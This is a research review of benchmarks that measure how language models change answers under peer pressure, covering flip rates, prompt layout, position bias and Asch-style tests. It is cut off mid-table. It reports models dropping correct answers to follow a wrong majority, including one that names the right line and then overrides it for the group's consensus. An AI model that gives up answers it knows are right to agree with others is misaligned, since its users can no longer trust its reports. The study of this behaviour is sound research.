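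The answer key is less definitive than a science exam's because it comes from a majority vote of five annotators, according to *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024). In that study, people rated how plausible each answer was, and the best answer to a Social IQA question averaged 3.98, the second-best 2.88 and the worst 2.12. The losing answers are often less likely rather than false. The top two answers are also 1.10 apart in CommonsenseQA, a similar set that Zhu and colleagues classed as objective. So the two studies classified rather similar questions in opposite ways.

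If Social IQA is counted among the question sets with answer keys, those four sets have an average flip rate of 34%, compared with 65% for the two polls. No opinion set with a low flip rate remains, so the label "opinion" looks more important than it did in the original classification.

I don't think this rules out confidence as the explanation, because models change their answers to hard factual questions nearly as often as their answers to the polls, and some models do so more often. GPT-4o changed 70% of its answers on GPQA-Diamond and 55% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 57% and 52% on the two polls. GPT-4.1 mini changed 49% and 46% on the same two factual sets, and 42% and 40% on the polls. All five GPT models in the study changed their answers least often on ARC-Challenge and second least often on Social IQA. Separating the effect of confidence from that of question type would require comparing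 factual and opinion questions on which the model was equally confident. Cho and colleagues pooled all the sets in their analysis of confidence, so they didn't make this comparison.

One small result suggests that the kind of question matters in itself. GPT-4o mini followed a peer described as its employer slightly more often than one described as an employee on MMLU-Pro and Social IQA, but slightly less often on both polls. The differences are only two to four points, but a general lack of confidence wouldn't reverse the effect of rank. The Social IQA result again resembles that of a factual set.

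An answer key also makes it possible to see how misleading a flip rate can be. The second-choice peer changed 51% of the answers on MMLU-Pro, but accuracy fell only from 45% to 41%. Changes from right to wrong exceeded changes from wrong to right by four points, so at most about 28 of the 51 points were changes from right to wrong. The rest were corrections or moves from one wrong answer to another. An opinion poll has no answer key, so its flip rate can't be broken down this way.

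### Which answer the peers give

On MMLU-Pro, replacing the model's second choice with its least likely option halved the flip rate. On OpinionQA, it lowered the rate only from 61% to 52%. This smaller drop may partly reflect the number of options rather than a willingness to accept almost any opinion. MMLU-Pro questions have 9.5 options on average and OpinionQA questions have 3.2. On a question with two options, the second choice and the least likely one are the same answer.

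Benchmarks differ in how they choose the wrong answer to push, and this alone can make their scores differ. Hu and Qu use the model's most probable error, while Qu and colleagues draw a wrong answer at random. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* derives the wrong option from the question's identification number, so all 23 models get the same one, but some models may consider that option much more probable than others do. Choosing from each model's own ranking has a similar problem, because a second choice can have a probability of 40% or of 0.1%.

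Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment mainly varied which answer the models were pushed toward. They wanted a task as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for a person, so they used ten sentences with a missing word, in the style of the 2015 SAT, an American college entrance exam. In one, Tom is usually ______ around his classmates but volunteers to give a speech. The six target models were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

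Each model first filled each blank 100 times, in separate conversations. The words it wrote at least five times counted as its own. Another model then supplied words that the target model had never written, at three distances in meaning from its most frequent word: near, medium and far. Next came multiple-choice questions, which offered two of these words and two fillers that were far in meaning. The model answered each question 100 times alone, and another 100 times for each group size after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten made-up participants. The participants all chose whichever of the two words the model had picked less often alone. The score is

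conformity shift = share choosing the pushed word with peers − share choosing it alone.

| The two words on offer | Questions | Questions with a significant rise at any group size | Mean shift with ten peers, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's most frequent word and another of its own | 36 | 31 | 49 |
| Its most frequent word and an unused near word | 60 | 38 | 30 |
| Its most frequent word and an unused medium word | 60 | 28 | 24 |
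| Its most frequent word and an unused far word | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| An unused near word and an unused medium word | 60 | 47 | 43 |
| An unused medium word and an unused far word | 60 | 3 | Below 1 |

All six models conformed. With ten peers, the shift between two of a model's own words ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average shift was already 22 points with one peer and barely changed between five and ten.

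The far words are the closest match here to the lines in Asch's experiment, because the peers' answer is plainly wrong. Asch's subjects matched the majority on a third of the critical trials, whereas no model shifted by more than two points towards a far word. Frontier models therefore resisted a plainly wrong consensus better than Asch's subjects did, at least on these ten sentences.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label the case where the model wrote both words itself "informational", since peers might resolve its uncertainty, and the case where it never used one of the words closer to "normative". They say these are only names for the two settings, and the detailed results support that caution. GPT-6 Luna never wrote "bashful" in the sentence about Tom, but it chose "bashful" over "shy" in 31% of the multiple-choice trials it answered alone, so the word was evidently acceptable to it without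 peers. Peers also moved the model between near and medium words, neither of which it had written, almost as much as between two of its own words. The shift seems to depend on how evenly matched the two options are, not on whether the model would have produced the word the peers pushed.

The change of format also makes it harder to tell what the model originally preferred. In a sentence about a boy who feels out of place at a new school, GPT-6 Sol's most frequent word was "isolation". When the multiple-choice question offered "isolation" and "alienation", it chose "alienation" every time, so the peers pushed "isolation". With five peers, the model chose "isolation" 84% of the time. The score counts this as conformity, even though "isolation" was the word the model used most without options. The same thing happened in seven of the twelve questions that paired two of a GPT-6 model's own words.

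Some shifts were away from the peers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described an empty gallery as "deserted" in 43% of trials when it answered alone, but in only 2% after five participants had chosen that word. Averaging over questions hides such reversals, and they would be hard to distinguish from chance if each question were asked only once.

### Difficulty and questions the model can check

Models generally conform more on harder questions. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the 23-model study found a correlation of −0.92 between the models' average accuracy in a subject and their conformity rate. Across models the correlation was weaker (−0.64), and the number of parameters used for each token did not predict conformity.

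The study attributes this to how well a model can check an answer for itself. On SimpleQA, which asks factual questions without offering options, conformity was 77.5% when the answer was a number, 74.4% when it was a date and 59.8% when it was a person. A model has little to check a wrong date against. A wrong date may also be more convincing, since a year that is off by one is closer to the truth than the wrong person's name.

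The researchers tested their explanation by dividing the MMLU subjects into 20 in which a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mainly test recall. Without step-by-step reasoning, models kept 70.7% of their right answers in the first group when peers gave wrong ones, and 76.3% in the second. Reasoning step by step raised the share kept in the first group by 7.2 points. It also raised by 9.6 points the share of mistakes that models in that group corrected when peers were right. Neither share changed reliably in the recall subjects. Benchmarks can therefore use questions with derivable answers to test whether a model does its own checking when it has the chance, but recall questions mostly measure whom it believes when it can't check.

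Lucky guesses exaggerate the effect of difficulty here too. The researchers estimate that they make up about 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. To remove them, the researchers kept only the right answers that the model had stuck to when a single peer gave a wrong one. Conformity to four wrong peers then fell from 22.8% to 14.7% on MMLU and from 54.8% to 34.4% on GPQA. This overcorrects, because it selects questions on which the model had already resisted pressure. Asking each question several times without peers, with the options in a different order each time, would remove many guesses and avoid this selection.

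Measuring difficulty by the target model's own accuracy is similarly circular, because that accuracy also decides which questions enter the test. *LLMs Trust Their Own* instead varies difficulty by design, using logic puzzles with three, five or seven objects and exam questions from high-school and college versions of the same five science subjects. The researchers also ranked the nine tasks for each model by how difficult they were for the *other* eleven models. Models still conformed more on the harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. This is better evidence, though it doesn't remove the guesses from each model's pool.

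Very easy sets have the opposite problem. A model that gets 93% of ARC-Challenge right and is nearly certain of its answers has little room to show peer influence, so two models could both score close to zero on influence and still differ a great deal on harder questions. The influence score itself can also have a ceiling. In the experiment with missing words, GPT-6 Sol chose "isolation" over "loneliness" 41% of the time alone and 100% of the time with five peers, so the shift of 59 points was the largest possible.

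A model may also be certain because it has seen the question before. MMLU and ARC have been public for years, and their questions and answer keys can end up in training data. A model will probably keep a memorised answer when peers disagree, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat a new question of the same difficulty. Keeping only questions the model answers correctly makes the problem worse, because it is more likely to get memorised questions right. New questions are the simplest safeguard, and famous experiments such as Asch's lines need new versions for the same reason.

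### Neutral answers and moral dilemmas

Answers to political questions are also harder to interpret because developers often train chatbots to stay neutral on them. A model asked alone about immigration may decline to answer or choose the middle of the scale. If it takes a side after seeing its peers' answers, it may have abandoned that default rather than changed its view. A model that declines both times will look fully independent, though its consistency may only reflect its training to stay neutral.

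The scoring determines whether such cases show up. Cho and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the listed options, so a refusal can't appear in their results. The 23-model study, which uses only factual questions, reports abstentions separately from conformity. Abstentions and switches to a third answer together make up 2% to 9% of the cases in which the model had answered correctly on its own. The share could be much larger on political questions.

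In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, including trolley problems and conflicts between privacy and security. After recording a model's first answer, they reminded it of that answer and showed it an argument for another position. The scale allowed neutral answers, and they analysed models that started at the midpoint separately. This makes sense because a model at 4 can move at most three steps, whereas one at 1 can move six and has to cross the midpoint to change sides.

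Arguments for nearby positions moved the models more than arguments for distant ones. When the argument favoured a position one or two steps away, the models typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap. At four steps or more, they closed only 7% to 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't become any more likely to choose the advocated position in any of 157 trials at those distances. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and accepted some distant positions more readily. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for ratings of how persuasive and clear each argument was, in case the distant arguments were weaker. They also adjusted for how extreme the model's first answer had been, because only a model near one end of the scale can face a very distant view.

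Wang and Koch conclude that this is a feature of moral judgment, since they didn't find it on factual questions. That comparison is weak because it used only 17 factual items, each with two possible answers at opposite ends of the scale, and only those on which the model's confidence was already at least 70%. A halfway position means very little on such questions, unlike on a moral dilemma. The experiment with missing words also showed a similar effect of distance without any moral content. Distance from the model's first answer probably matters for any question whose answers can be closer together or further apart.

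The same study placed each of seven models (all but Claude Sonnet 4.5) with three peers who argued for assigned positions. When all three opposed a model's first answer, the five more capable models ended up giving that answer a probability below one half in 41.5% of trials, and the two less capable ones did so in 91.5%. The questions have no correct answers, so nobody can say whether 41.5% is too high. The peers also gave arguments, so a model may have changed its judgment for good reasons.

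Moral dilemmas can also show a whole group moving in one direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone and then discuss them in pairs or threes. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help more people, all six models found the harm more acceptable in a group than alone. Groups of people show a similar shift. Compromise between the members' starting views would have left the average unchanged, so something else in the discussion must have moved it, perhaps the arguments. A flip rate alone wouldn't show that the changes had a common direction.

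### A trial that varied diagnostic certainty

*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks with different degrees of certainty. GPT-4o did three tasks with three options each. In the first, it picked the circle most similar to a target circle. In the second, it looked for a brain tumour in a medical image. In the third, it judged from a child's drawing of a house whether the child had depression, ADHD or typical development. The researchers expected conformity to rise as the tasks became less certain. The table shows the number of correct answers out of ten.

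| Task | Alone | Five wrong peers | Some right and some wrong peers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching circles | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Brain tumour | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from ten to zero on the drawings is large, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. With five wrong peers, the results for the circles and the tumour task differ by only one answer. With mixed peers, the model did better on the tumour task than on the circles, even though the circles were supposed to be more certain.

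The peers' authority rose along with the uncertainty of the three tasks, from "participants" for the circles to doctors for the tumour and psychiatrists for the drawings. The researchers ranked certainty by medical field and didn't measure it in the model, which was right every time on all three tasks when alone. The model also had to acknowledge each peer's answer before the next one appeared, which may have increased the pressure.

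The drawings also make it hard to say what counts as an error. Their answer key, like Social IQA's, rests on agreement among people, in this case experts. Hadar Shoval and colleagues question how far a diagnosis from such ambiguous material has a true answer. If expert agreement makes an answer right, five psychiatrists who agree on another answer are strong evidence against the key. The model's ten "errors" might then be a sensible response to the only expert opinion in the prompt.

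### What a balanced question set needs

A balanced set should include factual questions, opinion questions and questions with a consensus key, all matched on the model's confidence by the same selection rule. For example, an experimenter could choose only questions on which the model gives its first answer a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and the answer it is pushed towards a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. If the model still changed its answer more often on opinion questions, low confidence would no longer be a good explanation. For the questions that have a key, the experimenter can also calculate harmful and beneficial revision rates separately.

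The factual part needs enough questions that the model gets right and enough that it gets wrong. GPT-4o mini gets about 82 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong. If peers corrected half of those answers, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 11 points either way. On GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, the model gets too few right, about 69. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 385 right answers and 385 wrong ones, and a model that is right 93% of the time would have to answer some 5,500 questions to make that many mistakes. Adding harder questions, including both ones the model can work out and ones it can only recall, would take fewer questions.

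For each question, the experimenter should have the peers push at least one tempting answer and one implausible one, and should record the probability that the model gives each of these answers when alone. On opinion questions, the peers should push in both directions, because a model that leans to one side politically may follow peers on that side much more readily. The experimenter should count refusals and neutral answers in their own categories before and after the peers appear, so that a model that starts to take sides doesn't get the same score as one that changes sides.

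## How wording and layout change the score

Even when their question sets are well balanced, researchers write the prompts around the questions very differently. They may present the peers as people chatting or as a column of letters, keep the model's first answer in view or hide it, and call the exercise a study or mention no setting. Hu and Qu point out that such features often change together with the social cue, so researchers can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

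### One model in three tests

Results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, vary widely across these tests. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, it abandoned 79.6% of its right answers when six peers agreed on a wrong one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports a conformity rate of at most 16.9% against seven peers for all but one of its models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), models matched lines after five scripted peers had all named the wrong one, and Llama 3.1 8B never followed the peers.

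| | Qu and colleagues | *LLMs Trust Their Own* | Bose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | 79.6% | At most 16.9% | 0% |
| What counts | Any change from right to wrong | Only a change to the peers' answer | Following the peers' wrong answer |
| Model's earlier answer | Stays in the chat | Absent, new conversation | None, the peers answer first |
| Peers | Six first names, with lines such as "I would go with (B)" | Seven numbered participants, one letter each | Five scripted peers in a shared transcript |
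| Questions | Seven sets on science, reasoning and common sense | Nine tasks, including exams, puzzles and lines | Lines only |
| Reply | Answer and a confidence from 1 to 10 | One letter | Answer in a fixed format |

This comparison across papers is not a controlled test. The papers differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference affects the score, but some explanations are less likely than others.

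The scoring rule explains little of the gap between the first two columns. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, only 4.4% of answers were neither correct nor the peers' answer, so counting every error would have raised the average score by a few points at most. The questions don't explain the gap either, because it remains on the three sources that both studies use: ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro and a logic puzzle with seven objects. On each of these, Llama 3.1 8B conformed on at most 32% of trials in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, while the four models in the other study averaged between 57.5% and 71.0%.

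In the experiments described earlier that varied whether models could see their first answer, models gave in less when they could see it. Qu and colleagues kept the answer in view and still got by far the higher rate, so its visibility doesn't explain the difference either, at least not in any simple way.

A more likely explanation is that the model is asked twice. The second prompt says it may keep or change its answer, and Llama 3.1 8B seems very unstable when given that choice. Even when all six peers said they were unsure and named no option, it changed 44.0% of its answers. That figure includes answers that were wrong to begin with, which are easier to change, so it can't be subtracted from 79.6%. But it suggests that much of the score has little to do with what the peers answered.

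The layout changes some models' scores much more than others', so two models can look similar in one study and very different in another. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were also in both studies, and both scored at most 16.9% in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. With Qu and colleagues' prompt, Qwen's rate was 95.5% and Gemma's was 18.4%.

The results of the two line tasks probably differ for a simpler reason: the lengths were harder to compare in *LLMs Trust Their Own* than in Bose's test. In the first study, five models conformed on more than 32% of the line trials, all with eight billion parameters or fewer. The study has exactly five models that small, so Llama 3.1 8B must be one of them, although it scored 0% on Bose's lines. The study uses four equals signs for each unit of length, and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters matched only 70% of the lines correctly when alone. If they guessed whenever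 they couldn't tell, about one in five of their right answers was luck. In Bose's test, one model described the correct line as "15 units", which suggests that the prompt gave the lengths as numbers, and comparing two numbers is much easier than counting equals signs.

When Bito and colleagues had models vote on matters of taste, Llama 3.1 8B showed no conformity in any condition, while the other five models responded to their peers. It therefore makes little sense to call this model conformist or independent without specifying the prompt.

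Researchers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the layout the same throughout a study. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* uses 19 conditions that differ only in the block of peer answers and in one added instruction. The system prompt, the question and the request for an answer stay the same. This makes the difference in scores between two conditions much easier to interpret than either score alone, which may still depend on the shared layout.

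### Counts, lists and reasons

Cho and colleagues varied the layout on purpose. They gave GPT-4o mini up to 200 questions from each of their six sets and showed it a mixed group of peers. Some peers agreed with the model's answer alone, and the others all gave its second choice. The prompt presented this group in one of five formats:

- *Count*: how many agents support each answer.
- *Percentage*: what share of the agents support each answer.
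- *List*: the names of the agents behind each answer, in one sentence per answer.
- *Separate statements*: one sentence for each agent.
- *Reasons*: one sentence for each agent, with a justification.

The table shows how often the model changed its answer and how strongly these changes correlated with the *lead* of the agreeing peers, which is the number of agreeing peers minus the number of disagreeing peers. A correlation close to −1 would mean that the model switched when disagreeing peers outnumbered agreeing ones and kept its answer otherwise.

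| Format | Flip rate, factual | Correlation with lead, factual | Flip rate, opinion | Correlation with lead, opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count | 22% | −0.23 | 27% | −0.47 |
| Percentage | 22% | −0.37 | 30% | −0.56 |
| List | 21% | −0.23 | 30% | −0.31 |
| Separate statements | 21% | −0.14 | 28% | −0.33 |
| Reasons | 30% | −0.07 | 30% | −0.15 |

The flip rate hardly changes among the first four formats, but the correlations differ a great deal, so the format affects when the model switches. A benchmark that reported only the average flip rate would miss this effect. With counts and percentages, the model switched mostly when the disagreeing peers were in the majority, whatever the size of the group. With the other three formats, it switched often only when two or fewer peers agreed with it.

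Cho and colleagues call the lead the strongest predictor of a switch, but this is partly because the lead combines two effects of similar size. With percentages on factual questions, switching had a correlation of −0.28 with the number of agreeing peers and 0.25 with the number of disagreeing peers. If the two numbers vary independently and by similar amounts, the lead, which is the difference between them, will have a correlation of about (0.28 + 0.25)/√2 = 0.37 in size, as the study found. The lead's stronger correlation is therefore not separate evidence that the model compares the two sides.

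This model seems to have responded to the number of peers itself, not to repeated text. On both kinds of question, the number mattered more when the prompt gave counts than when it listed separate statements. Separate statements repeat an answer for every peer who holds it, while a count mentions it once, so if repetition had driven the switches, the number should have mattered more with separate statements. The model also seems to have used the number better when it didn't have to count the peers.

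Reasons differ from changes in wording or layout because they add information. They raised the flip rate on factual questions by eight or nine points and made the number of peers almost irrelevant. The number of peers should matter little if the model is judging the arguments, since more supporters don't make an argument better. On opinion questions, reasons hardly changed the flip rate.

### The same peers in a different order

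Cho and colleagues also varied the order of the peers, and the model switched more often when the prompt presented the disagreeing peers before the agreeing ones. The researchers describe the difference as strong, but they show it only as a colour map averaged over the five formats, so its size isn't clear.

Order effects are a problem for the view that a changed answer is simply an updated belief. Suppose three peers say A and two say C. Under Bayes' rule, the order of their answers makes no difference, so a model that used only the peers' information would give the same answer whichever group the prompt listed first. If the order changes the answer, something other than that information must have contributed.

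Order may carry information when peers make separate statements, since later speakers may have copied earlier ones, but this hardly applies to a pair of percentages, where nobody speaks first. The published comparison averages over all five formats, so it doesn't show whether the effect persists with percentages. The results also don't rule out a weaker version of the belief view, in which the model treats the peers as evidence but gives too much weight to what it reads first.

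The direction of the effect is also evidence against the simplest copying explanation, which is that the model tends to repeat the most recent answer in the prompt. If that were true, the model should have switched more when the disagreeing peers came last.

In a later experiment, Cho and colleagues changed several features of the prompt at once. Five copies of the model answered a question, then each saw the other four's answers and could revise its own. In one version, the peers had graduate degrees and gave reasons, and the answers that disagreed with the model's came first. In the other, the peers had high school diplomas and gave no reasons, and the answers that agreed came first. The flip rate was 63% in the first version and 36% in the second on MMLU-Pro, and 59% and 23% on GlobalOpinionQA. Telling the model to "be agreeable" or to "be stubborn" made almost no difference. The rate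 was 55% with either instruction on MMLU-Pro, and 44% and 46% respectively on GlobalOpinionQA. The comparison can't show how much of the 27-point gap on MMLU-Pro is due to order, because the reasons and the degrees changed with it.

### Naming the experiment

Psychology textbooks routinely describe Asch's experiment and its result, so both are presumably in every large model's training data. A model that agrees with a wrong majority about the length of a line may be reacting to the majority, but it may also have recognised the experiment and be imitating its subjects. Bose built the benchmark PsyAgentBench to try to distinguish these explanations.

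It varies two features of the prompt and tests every combination. The system prompt either tells the model that it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or describes a routine group task. The task is either the textbook one with lines or an invented one with the same structure, in which the model matches strings of symbols. Each cell of the table is based on 120 trials.

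| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Without the name, none of the models conformed meaningfully. With it, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed the wrong majority five times out of six. Its replies often gave the correct line and then overrode it, citing the group's consensus as the reason, so the name didn't make the model misjudge the lines.

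The two main explanations are that the model recognised the experiment and acted out its famous result, and that it took the word "conformity" as a hint about what to do. The second would require no knowledge of Asch.

The drop in conformity from 83.3% on lines to 39.2% on symbols supports the explanation that the model recognises Asch's experiment. The hint is the same in both tasks, so a model that only followed the hint should have conformed about equally on each. But 39.2% is still high for a task that appears in no textbook. Either the hint has some effect by itself, or the model recognises the general idea of Asch's experiment even when the material is new.

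The size of the effect fits poorly with the idea that the model recognized Asch's experiment and reproduced its published figures. A model doing that would conform on about a third of the trials, but this one conformed more than twice as often.

Bose ran four other classic experiments on gpt-oss-120B and found that naming a bias in the prompt doesn't necessarily make the model display it. In the sunk cost experiment, people tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model abandoned the project just as readily when the prompt named the experiment. Naming a study of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, didn't change the result on familiar facts either. In a test of framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes appear as gains or losses, naming the experiment did produce the effect,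 which was stronger on invented scenarios than on the textbook one. "Conformity" may still be a special case, since the word describes fairly directly what the subject is supposed to do.

Giving the line task a wrong name would be a good way to test whether a model recognises Asch's experiment or follows the label in the prompt. Bose proposes this test but hasn't run it. If the prompt called the task a study of anchoring, a model that recognised the experiment from the lines might still conform, while one that followed the label should not. Another option would be to call it Asch's study of *independence*, which is also accurate. A model that recognised the experiment would again be expected to conform, and one that followed the label would be expected not to.

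Llama 3.3 70B showed a clearer sign of memory, but only when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. It then conformed on 46.2% of the trials with lines, compared with 3.8% on the invented task. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this drop, because the Llama models made more mistakes on the invented task when alone, and harder tasks normally raise conformity. For gpt-oss-120B, the corresponding rates were 96.7% and 85.8%, so once the prompt also asked for harmony, this model conformed almost as often without the textbook material.

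These results cover three open-weight models, and only one of them reacted to the name alone. Each version of the task was a single scenario, all runs went through one provider, and nobody has repeated the test on frontier models. The 83.3% therefore applies to one model and one sentence. Bose suggests that some reported conformity may be a response to such labels, but the result doesn't show that other benchmarks have measured recognition, particularly since most of them use exam questions and don't mention Asch. Among the other tests described here, the line task in *LLMs Trust Their Own* is the most exposed to this problem, because its prompt announces a visual perception study about line length. But difficulty is the likelier cause of its high scores, since they came from the small models, which also had the most trouble matching the lines, and Bose's unnamed lines produced no conformity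 at all.

### The position of the options

The order of the options can change a model's answer even when no peers are present. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. They tested all 32 combinations of the order of the sets, their labels, the wording of the question and whether the model had to explain its answer. Since each set appeared equally often in each place and under each label, an unbiased model would have chosen each place and each label half the time.

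GPT-4 chose the first set in 63% of cases, and chose the label B over C in 74%. In the most ordinary layout, where the sets were labelled A, B and C in that order and the prompt asked which was closer, it chose B 92% of the time. Llama 3.1 showed similar biases, and in its worst layout it chose the first option 99% of the time. Many of these comparisons had no obvious answer, so bias probably affected the results more than it would on exam questions.

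Position bias can change the result of a peer-influence test, even though the test compares two answers to the same question and the bias is present in both. Suppose a model's knowledge favours the correct answer over the pushed answer by 4 to 1, six peers triple the odds of the pushed answer, and being listed first doubles an option's odds. If the pushed answer comes first, the odds in favour of the correct answer are 4 to 2 alone and 4 to 6 with peers, so the model switches. If the correct answer comes first, they are 8 to 1 alone and 8 to 3 with peers, so the model keeps its answer. The model's knowledge and the peers' influence are the same in both layouts, but the first result counts as conformity and the second as resistance. Position bias also produces more lucky right answers when the correct option is in the favoured position.

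*LLMs Trust Their Own* spreads the correct answers evenly over the letters, so the average doesn't depend on one favoured letter. To find out whether a particular answer would have changed in another position, however, the experimenter has to ask the same question in several orders. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) averages a model's answers over every order of the options, which separates its preference for an answer from its preference for a letter. A question with four options has 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each answer under each letter once.

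The peers can also name the answer itself instead of its letter, as in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, where the peers' lines contain the word a participant chose. These lines then don't reinforce a model's existing preference for the letter B.

Other remedies are less reliable. Brucks and Toubia told the models that the order and labels were random, which didn't help. Asking for an explanation reduced the order and label biases in GPT-4, but made GPT-3 favour the first option even more. Averaging over all combinations removed both biases. Brucks and Toubia conclude that no prompt is neutral, so looking for the best one is probably futile. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) supports this, since the best prompt template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

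### How many wordings a benchmark needs

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested five introductions to the same list of peers, framing it for example as a survey or as a discussion. With every introduction, all three models, including GPT-5 mini, became more likely to choose an opinion as more peers held it, and the increase followed an S-shaped curve. The introduction changed how steep the curve was and how much it leaned towards one side. The finding that these models follow majorities is therefore more reliable than any particular number attached to it.

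Studies outside this field have used from five wordings to several dozen. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five for each type of task, but one of them adds worked examples and another asks for step-by-step reasoning. In a peer-influence test these would be separate conditions, because reasoning alone halved conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) has a language model write up to ten versions of each question. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) keeps the benchmark's own text unchanged and varies only the parts around it, which gives 54 versions of every prompt. Cost limited this test to three models. Keeping the question unchanged suits peer-influence tests well, since rewording it might make it harder.

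The number of wordings needed depends on how much the score varies between them. If the standard deviation is ten points, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 12 points with five wordings, 7 with ten, 5 with twenty and 3 with forty. Ten points is plausible, because Hu and Qu's two layouts without a speaker differed by 22 points on the same models and questions. Five wordings are thus enough to notice a problem, but a reasonably precise average requires around twenty. The wordings also have to differ in ways that could affect the score. Twenty paraphrases of one introductory sentence, all followed by the same column of letters, do not test the effect of the column.

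A benchmark could, for instance, combine three introductions, two layouts for the peers' answers, two settings (a study or none) and four rotations of the options, which makes 48 prompts. Not every question has to be tested with all of them. If 400 questions are each tested with 12 prompts, spread evenly, every prompt is used with 100 questions. Each wording also needs its own control without peers, and ideally its own no-source condition, because a wording that makes the model unstable will raise both scores.

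Random variation between samples can look like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises robustness tests for drawing only one answer per prompt. If a model has a 20% chance of switching its answer on each of 100 questions, ten runs of the same prompt will typically produce scores that span about 12 points. Repeating each prompt several times shows how much of the spread is due to chance.

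The spread itself can be reported in several ways, which answer different questions. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a score that compares every pair of wordings for a question and averages the differences:

*S* = Σ |*Yᵢ* − *Yⱼ*| / (number of pairs).

Here *Y* would be 1 if the model follows its peers under a wording and 0 if it doesn't. If the model follows them under 6 of a question's 12 wordings, *Y* differs in 36 of the 66 pairs of wordings, so *S* is 0.55. If the wording makes no difference, *S* is 0. The benchmark then averages *S* over all questions.

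*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three accuracy figures: the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, on average, and under at least one. Benchmarks for peer influence can easily use the same three figures for how often a model follows wrong peers. Suppose two models both do so 20% of the time on average over ten wordings. If the first always follows them on the same fifth of the questions, all three figures are 20%. If the second follows them at random, it does so under every wording on almost no questions, and under at least one wording on 89% of them. The first model is vulnerable only on specific questions, while someone who tries enough prompts can overturn almost any of the second model's answers. The "every wording" and "at least one" figures depend on the number of wordings, so they are comparable only between benchmarks that use the same number.

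Benchmark designers can find out which features of the prompt matter by using the method of Crainic, Yee and Koh in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. They list the prompts that a researcher could reasonably choose for a survey, run them all, and calculate how much of the variation in the answers is due to each choice. For a peer-influence test, this could show that the layout of the peers' answers accounts for, say, half of the variation and the introduction for very little. Researchers would then know what to hold fixed in later studies.

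Prompt wording can also change how models rank. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tried about 40 prompts per task on six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and comparison. The choice of prompts could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the standard prompts. A benchmark that ranks chatbots by conformity should therefore report how often two models swap places when the wording changes, and treat them as tied if they swap often.

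## Whether a changed answer is a changed belief

A model could give its peers' answer under every wording and layout without having changed its mind. Some of Asch's subjects knew which line was right and still named another. What counts as a belief is less clear in a language model than in a person, so researchers have to choose something they can measure.

The model that correctly named Mercury as the planet with the shortest trip around the sun switched to Mars after six participants chose it. The table lists four signs that the model now believes the answer is Mars, with another possible explanation for each.

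| What to measure | Sign that the model believes "Mars" | How it could arise without a changed belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Mars has a high probability | The prompt has in effect told the model what to write |
| Consistency | The model also answers Mars in other wordings, and puts Mars's year below Mercury's | The model takes the peers' answer as a premise for the sake of the conversation |
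| Persistence | The model still answers Mars when the peers are gone | The model is repeating its own last answer |
| Internal representation | The model's internal activity treats Mars as the fastest planet | The activity only reflects the word the model is about to write |

Studies of peer influence have tried the first and the last of these directly, and the middle two only in part.

### Probability and reported confidence

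Across all the harmful revisions Hu and Qu recorded, the new wrong answer had an average probability of 0.92, and its probability was above 0.9 in 77.1% of them. The correct answer had a probability of about 0.90 before the revision, so the models were about as confident in their new answers as they had been in the old ones.

Qu and colleagues instead asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 with each answer. The table shows how much the rating changed when a model revised its answer.

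| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.70 | −0.94 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
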